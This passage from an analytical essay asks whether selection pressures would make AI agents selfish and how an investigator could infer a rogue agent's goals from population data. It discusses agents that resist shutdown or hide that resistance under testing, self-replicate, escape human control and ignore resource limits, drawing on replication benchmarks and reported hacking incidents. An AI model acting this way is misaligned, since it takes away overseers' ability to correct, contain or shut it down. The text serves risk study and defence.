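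Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet them, yet people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The result of such selection depends on what the breeders want.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, Boudry and Friederich thought AIs were still domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 had not produced GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army might deliberately select the most lethal ones, just as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

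They mainly object that Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection" partway through. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AIs will undergo it, and then expects the selfishness that usually comes from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. They also warn against confusing selfish genes with selfish animals. Even if we say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, it doesn't follow that the spaniel itself is selfish.

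Hendrycks partly anticipated the complaint. In an appendix, he says that people rarely choose AIs freely but choose whatever keeps them competitive, so calling the process artificial selection does not make it safer. This is a fair point about the freight companies, whose managers might have preferred law-abiding agents but could not have stayed competitive with them. But it doesn't show that competition always rewards selfishness. If customers avoid freight companies with criminal agents, the same pressure would favour obedience.

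He also argues that selection for good behaviour may favour agents that hide bad behaviour. Most AIs may be unable to hide it at first, but people will be less likely to switch off the few that can, so deception should become more common. A small calculation suggests that this effect could be weak. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents, of which 880 accept shutdown, 100 openly resist it, and 20 resist it only when they think nobody is testing them. The developer tests them all and deletes the 100 open resisters. The hidden resisters' share rises from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent and stays there however often the developer repeats the test, because the 880 agents that accept shutdown also pass. To become common, the hidden resisters would need some other advantage, such as copying themselves more often after testing.

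Boudry and Friederich object that deceptive intentions already seem to presuppose selfishness, so Hendrycks's argument may be circular. This is a good objection if Hendrycks is explaining how selfish agents first arise, which is Neander's creation question. It is weaker if he is explaining how they become common, which is her persistence question, because selection always needs some variants to start with. Boudry and Friederich also say that a properly Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

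The Negative View limits their reply as much as it limits Hendrycks's argument. Breeding may explain why most spaniels are gentle, but if the Negative View is true, it doesn't explain why a particular spaniel is gentle. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that domestication has not completely removed wolf traits from dogs, and they still sometimes bite. An owner whose dog has bitten someone will learn little about that dog from the breed's reputation.

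Developers can do more than breeders, though, because they can change an existing model's weights. Boudry mentions that when a chatbot behaves dangerously, its company hurries to update the model. A breeder can try to train a dog that bites or stop it from having puppies, but cannot change its genes. The comparison with domestication therefore leaves out the part of AI development that best explains why an individual model is docile.

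### When AIs go feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs could escape human control and go feral, as a domestic animal does when it escapes and chooses its own mates. AIs would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision, and if the copies also varied, blind selection could begin. They agree with Hendrycks that competition among such AIs over many generations could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. This might happen through human error or because somebody intended it. They quote Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build their offspring there.

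But they don't think escaping human control would always lead to blind selection. Very intelligent AIs might plan their own successors, much as engineers plan the next version of an aircraft. Selection would then depend on those AIs' goals, which could be good or bad for people.

Writing the paper changed both authors' minds somewhat. Boudry says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich worries less about evolution producing selfish AIs but still worries about other disasters.

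Boudry and Friederich's concession covers the rogue agents from the start of this report, but it is about which kinds of agent would arise and spread. Suppose a feral population has spent a year competing for servers, and most of its members now resist shutdown. That would not surprise Boudry and Friederich, but one member might still have started this morning with garbled instructions that make it shut down whenever anyone asks.

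### Cowen's demand for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks reached such an extreme conclusion, a probability of doom above 80 per cent, without building an explicit model. Evolutionary biology and economics have plenty of models that Hendrycks could have adapted. Cowen also doubts that stories such as the one about the Paris dog are typical enough to be useful.

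He wants any model to assume that people will, at least for a while, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. He also wants it to assume that people can make contracts with AIs as they do with employees, setting the terms so that doing the job well is in the AI's interest. If an AI did no work under such a contract, people might stop investing in it.

The two assumptions affect individual agents differently. Customers' preferences change which AIs become common, while a contract can change what a particular AI does by offering it something it wants. But the contract works only if we know what the AI wants, and we may not be able to learn that from an account of which agents have spread.

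Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model meets part of Cowen's demand because it makes its assumptions about training explicit. But it mainly models which motivations training produces in an AI, not a market in which customers choose among AIs.

A very simple model can include Cowen's first assumption. Suppose that each obedient agent leaves one agent a year, counting itself. A ruthless agent earns its customer more, so it leaves 1.2 on average if nobody catches it cheating. If the customer does catch it, the customer deletes it and it leaves none. Where *d* is the share of ruthless agents that customers catch each year, the average number of agents left by a ruthless one is:

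$$1.2 \times (1-d)$$

Ruthless agents spread only if this is more than 1, which requires customers to catch fewer than one in six of them each year. If customers catch 5 per cent a year, ruthless agents grow from 1 per cent of the market to half of it in about 35 years. If customers catch 25 per cent, ruthless agents decline from the start. The same model can therefore produce both Hendrycks's prediction and Boudry and Friederich's, depending on the value of *d*. In a feral population with no customers, *d* would be zero.

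Boudry and Friederich offer some evidence that *d* can be high. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. They say the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. But a plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a customer may never find out that an agent lied to a supplier. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and even its developers do not fully understand how it works.

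The model assumes that some agents are ruthless and that their copies will be too. Cowen was right to ask for a model like this, because the disagreement about which agents will spread is largely about quantities that nobody has measured. But even measuring all of them would not explain why one agent cheated its customer.

### Moral beliefs and the mother who cares for her children

Philosophers have debated a similar inference about moral beliefs. The premise of an evolutionary debunking argument is that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs, and the conclusion is that those beliefs are not knowledge, at least if moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* sets out the usual reasoning. A mother who believes she ought to care for her children will be more strongly motivated to do so, which helps her leave descendants.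 The belief would have this advantage even if it were false, so selection could have favoured it whether or not it was true.

If the Negative View is true, this argument has a gap, because selection may explain why most parents believe that they should care for their children, but not why a particular mother does. Her genes, upbringing and own thinking explain her belief. Kieran Setiya has connected debunking arguments with the Negative View, as has Mogensen (2016) in *Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?*. On this objection, debunking arguments are based on a mistake about what selection explains, so we can reject them without first settling any difficult questions about morality or knowledge. *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* replies that the objection rests on a mistaken view of selection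 explanations and their relation to justification.

A debunker can avoid the gap fairly simply by relying on what the mother inherited and how, which defenders of the Negative View already accept as an explanation of an individual's traits. If she got her belief from her parents, who got it from theirs, and nothing along the way depended on whether it was true, she may have reason to doubt it. Similarly, if a man set his watch by his neighbour's, the neighbour set hers by someone else's, and nobody in the chain ever checked a reliable clock, he has good reason to doubt his watch. He doesn't need to know why most watches in the town show the same time.

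Mogensen's earlier work also considers evolutionary explanations other than selection. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014) argues that the usual selection-based arguments fail but that one based on the accidents of our ancestry can succeed. Our moral outlook may reflect such accidents, much as a whale's horizontal tail reflects its descent. *The Debunking Challenge to Realism* (Levy and Levy 2016) reports that in 2015 Mogensen went further and argued that evolutionary explanations of this general kind, which biologists call ultimate explanations, have no debunking force. Levy and Levy defend a role for evolution in the debate.

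Only part of this carries over to AI agents. The debunker wants to know whether a belief is justified, and can perhaps show that it isn't without fully explaining why the mother holds it. An investigator who asks what motivates a rogue agent wants a full explanation of its motives. Like the debunker, she can trace the inheritance from the agent back to its maker and so on, but she has to find out what each agent passed on, not just that its ancestors did well.

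The way evolutionary debunking arguments use words may be a closer parallel. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that debunkers switch between two readings of their central claim, one plausibly true but irrelevant to knowledge, the other relevant but false. "Selfish AIs will become influential" also has two readings. If "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads an agent's information, the claim is plausible under enough competition. If "selfish" describes what each agent wants, the claim may be true of some populations, but selection alone doesn't establish it.

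### Hendrycks's argument without incentives

If the Negative View is true, Hendrycks can still make a conditional claim about populations. If AI agents differ in ways their copies inherit, and if harmful behaviour gains them more copies than they lose to oversight, then harmful agents will tend to become common. If these agents also control money or machines, they will become influential too. Boudry and Friederich dispute whether the second condition will hold in a market, but largely accept that it could hold among feral AIs.

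Much of Hendrycks's warning requires only that selection explain how common selfish goals are among AI agents. If 900 of the 1,000 agents running a power grid conceal their mistakes, the grid is in danger whether or not selection explains any one agent's concealment. The Negative View is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the risk he describes.

He would have to give up the claim that selection by itself gives an agent an incentive to act against people, but he could replace it with claims about what training rewards, what instructions companies write under pressure, and what agents pass to their copies. These claims might be true, and they would be more useful to a regulator. Shutting down the freight agents that break the law would change how many such agents there are, while forbidding companies to loosen their agents' instructions would keep an individual agent from starting to break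 the law.

Imitation, which Hendrycks also counts as retention, is harder to classify. If selection had made deceptive agents common and a new agent learned to deceive by imitating them, selection could help explain why that agent deceives, as in Lewens's case.

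## A rogue agent with unknown goals: what population frequencies tell us

Suppose an investigator finds an unfamiliar agent on a rented server. It started a copy of itself this morning, and nobody admits to running it. She wants to know whether it is copy-seeking or task-bound, but she has only a survey of its population. This is the population that grew from a million agents to about 15.7 million over 40 rounds of copying, and 94 per cent of it is now copy-seeking. For simplicity, suppose also that the task-bound agents have just begun work that requires copies. They now copy themselves as often as the copy-seekers do, so this morning's copy doesn't help her tell which kind of agent she has found.

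If she has no reason to think this agent unusual, she should put the probability that it is copy-seeking at about 94 per cent. This prediction is sound even if the Negative View is true. But as with the children in Sober's reading room, it doesn't explain how this agent came to have its goal.

The prediction would be equally good if an operator's retraining, rather than selection, had produced the 94 per cent. So finding that the agent is copy-seeking wouldn't show that selection explains its goal. An explanation can also be right where a prediction would have failed. If only 1 per cent of the population were copy-seekers, the investigator would have predicted that this agent wasn't one, but its fine-tuning could still fully explain why it was.

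### From 94 per cent to 60 or 98

A share of 94 per cent means odds of about 14.8 to 1. Bayes' rule tells the investigator how to revise these odds when she learns something new about the agent:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if copy-seeking})}{P(\text{evidence if task-bound})}$$

Suppose she sees the agent delete its new copy as soon as a job is finished. Half of all task-bound agents would do this, but only one in 20 copy-seekers would. A task-bound agent is therefore ten times more likely to do this, and the odds that the agent is a copy-seeker fall to 1.48 to 1, a probability of about 60 per cent. It is still more likely to be a copy-seeker because copy-seekers are so much more common.

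A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower the probability that the agent is a copy-seeker to about 13 per cent. If she watches the agent delete another copy, that evidence may not be independent of the first, because the agent may know that someone is watching. If eight in 20 copy-seekers would delete their copies under observation, even the first deletion would be only slightly more likely from a task-bound agent, and the probability after it would be about 92 per cent.

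The probability also depends on how she found the agent. If copy-seekers rent more servers and so are three times as likely as other agents to attract attention, the odds that a found agent is a copy-seeker are about 44.5 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If they instead hide so well that investigators are only a tenth as likely to find them, the probability is 60 per cent again.

She should be careful not to make this correction twice. If the 94 per cent comes from a count of agents that investigators had already found in the same way, it already reflects the fact that copy-seekers are easier to find. It would then be the right figure for her agent, and copy-seekers would make up only about 83 per cent of the whole population.

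### Which population to count it in

Now suppose the agent's log gives the date on which it started. In this population, only copy-seekers made copies during the 40 rounds, so the date makes an enormous difference:

| What she knows about the agent | Number of such agents | Share that are copy-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to this population | 15.7 million | 94% |
| It was running on the first day | 1 million | 1% |
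| It started during the 40 rounds | 14.7 million | 100% |

All three percentages are correct, and an agent that was running on the first day belongs to both of the first two groups. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Here, she should use everything she knows. If she knows the agent was running on the first day, the probability that it is copy-seeking is 1 per cent. The later selection doesn't change that probability, because it only added new agents, and all the first-day agents are still running with their original goals.

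In the other population, companies blocked copying and shut down task-bound agents. Every remaining agent was running on the first day, but 94 per cent of them are copy-seeking, so an agent's survival is good evidence of its goal. If she opened the first-day file of an agent chosen at random from the original million, the probability that it was copy-seeking would be 1 per cent again, because the shutdowns could not have affected which file she opened. Selection that happens after an agent starts is evidence about that agent's goal only if it affects whether she comes across the agent.

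Most cases are harder than this. Suppose the company that owns the server hosts 40,000 agents, of which 10,000 are copy-seeking. Four have instructions much like her agent's, and three of those four are copy-seeking. She could defend 94 per cent as the probability that her agent is copy-seeking, or 25 per cent based on all the company's agents, or 75 per cent based on the four similar ones. Those four resemble hers most, but they are a very small sample. The narrowest group contains only her agent, and its share of copy-seekers is either zero or 100 per cent, depending on whether her agent is copy-seeking, which is what she is trying to find out.

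A small group can still be very informative if its members are exact copies. If another agent has the same weights, instructions and memory as hers, she would learn more from testing that one agent thoroughly than from surveying all 15.7 million. Her conclusion would rest on what the two agents share, so it would hardly matter how common their goal was among other agents.

### Has anyone found such a population?

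As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a self-sustaining population of rogue agents, so nobody has a real figure to replace the 94 per cent.

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a threat model describing how such a population might arise. In it, AI agents get control of their own weights, earn or steal money, use it to obtain computing power, and make copies that authorities struggle to shut down. METR saw no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but it had not found any such agents.

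*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then tried to measure how close models were to self-replication. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, which covered obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, starting copies on other computers and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions. Models could rent servers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. UK AISI's post about the benchmark added that a model could succeed at every separate task and still be unable to complete the whole process.

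Later experiments tested the whole process. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic's Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in some scenarios. In October 2026, Anthropic published its own experiments with much smaller models. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that these models could do many of the individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic thought they might be able to by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the resulting population might take days to double.

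Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the Anthropic paper interesting but suspected some "vendor exaggeration". Even if Anthropic is right about what these models can do, laboratory experiments cannot show that any agents are spreading outside the laboratory, or what goals such agents would have.

The example of 1,200 agents taking a hacking test, 700 of which joined an attack, resembles a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports similar numbers, and adds that most of the year's incidents happened during evaluations and that none involved AI systems independently launching attacks in the wild.

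These agents seem to have been focused more on their tasks than on copying themselves. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents did what they had been trained to do and communicated because training had rewarded it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies partly blamed tasks that were too hard or even impossible. Both explanations are developmental. The 58 per cent participation rate would also be a poor guide to an unknown agent on a rented server, because all 1,200 agents were in the same unusual situation.

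In late 2026, Google reported finding software that discovers and exploits security flaws without supervision. But TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes it as a tool of human criminals, whose choice of victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education. The software is evidence that attacks can run without supervision, but not that a population of agents is sustaining itself.

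The lack of a public record is only moderately reassuring. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests and other internal work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. In its assessment, Anthropic says the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. But the search could only find agents whose transcripts Anthropic had. A rogue agent that had been quietly paying its own bills for a year might not appear in any company's files.

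### Characters that spread as text files

Rogue agents might not need to copy model weights to multiply. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model work on long tasks. These agents differ from one another in a few text files, which total about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much. Such an agent can therefore replicate by copying its text files to another server and using a company's model over the internet. According to the post, this will probably happen sooner than copying with weights but do less harm, and the danger is comparable to that of computer viruses.

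Such agents could easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Any edit to the files is a new variation, and copies inherit it. But their family trees could be messy because, according to the post, they are likely to split and combine freely. An agent might get its instructions from one maker and its memory from another, so an investigator would have to trace each file separately.

The post also warns against inferring a motive from an agent's success. The agents that spread might be the most motivated to spread, or they might just be better at planning or getting resources. Defining the fittest agents as those that spread does not explain why they spread.

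An investigator who found one of these agents could start by reading its files. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent starts every session by reading a file called SOUL.md, which describes its personality, values and way of communicating. If the file includes an instruction always to keep a spare copy running, she has probably found the source of the agent's goal. She would still want to compare the file with the maker's version, to see whether the agent inherited that instruction or added it later.

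A harmless file would be less conclusive, because the agent's goal might come from the model that reads the file. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* treats much of an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character the model has learned to play. It leaves open whether training also gives the model goals separate from the character's. If it does, an agent could become copy-seeking by switching to another company's model, without any change to its files.

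Characters can also spread without any agent copying anything. *Selection pressures on LM personas* describes how people post conversations with AI models online, where the text can become training data for later models. Characters that attract attention and discussion are then likely to have more influence on those models. If a copy-seeking character spread this way, a count of running copies would miss it. An agent built on a later model might seek copies because of those posts, even though its maker did not seek them.

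### Which evidence answers which question

The investigator may want to know several things about the agent and its population, and they call for different evidence:

| Question | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|
| What goal does this agent have? | Tests of the agent or of an exact copy |
| Why does it have that goal? | Records of how its weights were trained, the instructions and memory it received, and its logs since it started |
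| Why is the goal so common? | Counts of copies, shutdowns and changes of goal across many lineages |
| Did the goal itself help agents spread? | Comparisons between lineages with different goals but similar money, skills and servers |

A test of the agent has to measure more than whether it can copy itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep an overloaded service running smoothly, which required extra copies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in all ten trials, but Qwen made more copies than the job needed every time, while Claude never did. Qwen made 66 new copies in total and Claude made 20.

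Making too many copies still doesn't prove that a model has copying as a goal. Another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, made too many in every trial when it acted without reasoning first, and in 80 per cent of trials when it reasoned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make a model more certain that it has finished the task. If so, the extra copies come from doubt about whether the task is finished.

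They also forbade the models to use more of the system's resources, a ban that conflicted with the job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, while Qwen3-32B without reasoning still did so in nine trials out of ten. An agent that ignores the ban might want copies, or it might put the job first. The investigator could tell which by cancelling the job. An agent that made copies only to do the job would then have no reason to keep them, though one that wanted copies might also give them up if it suspected a test.

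To find out whether selection made a goal common, an investigator needs to know which earlier agents the current ones came from. Suppose a population has 200 copy-seekers and 800 task-bound agents at the start of a month and 600 of each at the end. The copy-seekers' share has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, which looks like selection for copy-seeking.

If all 600 copy-seekers are original copy-seekers or their copies, that group has tripled while the task-bound group has shrunk by a quarter, so selection favoured copy-seekers. But suppose 400 of the 600 came from the task-bound group and changed their goal because of something they read. Then the original copy-seekers and their copies still number 200, while the original task-bound agents and their copies have grown from 800 to 1,000, so selection worked against copy-seekers even though they became more common.

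She should also count lineages as well as agents. Suppose one of the 200 original copy-seekers happened to find free servers and now accounts for 401 of the 600, while the other 199 have left one agent each. The free servers explain the growth, and 401 agents with a single ancestor are very weak evidence that wanting copies helped. She would have much better evidence if most of the 200 lineages had roughly tripled.

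### Changing agents or limiting their copies

She may not need to explain the agent's goal before she acts. If it costs $1,000 to isolate an agent and a copy-seeker left alone does $20,000 of damage, she should isolate any agent that has more than a 5 per cent chance of being a copy-seeker. She should therefore isolate the agents with a 94 per cent and a 13 per cent chance, but not the one that has been running since the first day, which has a 1 per cent chance. The frequency is enough for this decision, but not for working out how to prevent more cases.

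Suppose 1,000 rogue agents all use the same company's model, and 940 of them are copy-seeking. If server companies block all copying, those 940 agents will still try to copy themselves. If the model's developer retrains it so that nine in ten copy-seekers lose the goal, only 94 remain. But if those 94 can still copy themselves and grow by 20 per cent a round while the others stay at 906, copy-seekers will be the majority again after 13 rounds. Retraining changes the goals of existing agents, and blocking copying keeps the remaining copy-seekers from reversing that change in the population.

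Records of where the copy-seekers came from can show which measure is more urgent. If nearly all of them descend from one badly fine-tuned agent, the priority is to stop that lineage from copying itself. If they come from hundreds of unrelated customers who all downloaded the same instructions, the priority is to correct those instructions, because blocking copies will do little to prevent new cases as more customers download the instructions.

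The choice also depends on who can reach the agents. *Personality self-replicators* suggests that server companies, model providers and financial services should all plan how to detect and block agents that spread as text files. Of the three, only model providers can change how these agents behave by changing the model they use. The agents might respond by switching to another provider or to a model that anyone can download. If an agent carries its own weights, no provider can retrain it. Limiting its copies may then be the only option, even if the investigator knows which line in its instructions made it copy-seeking.
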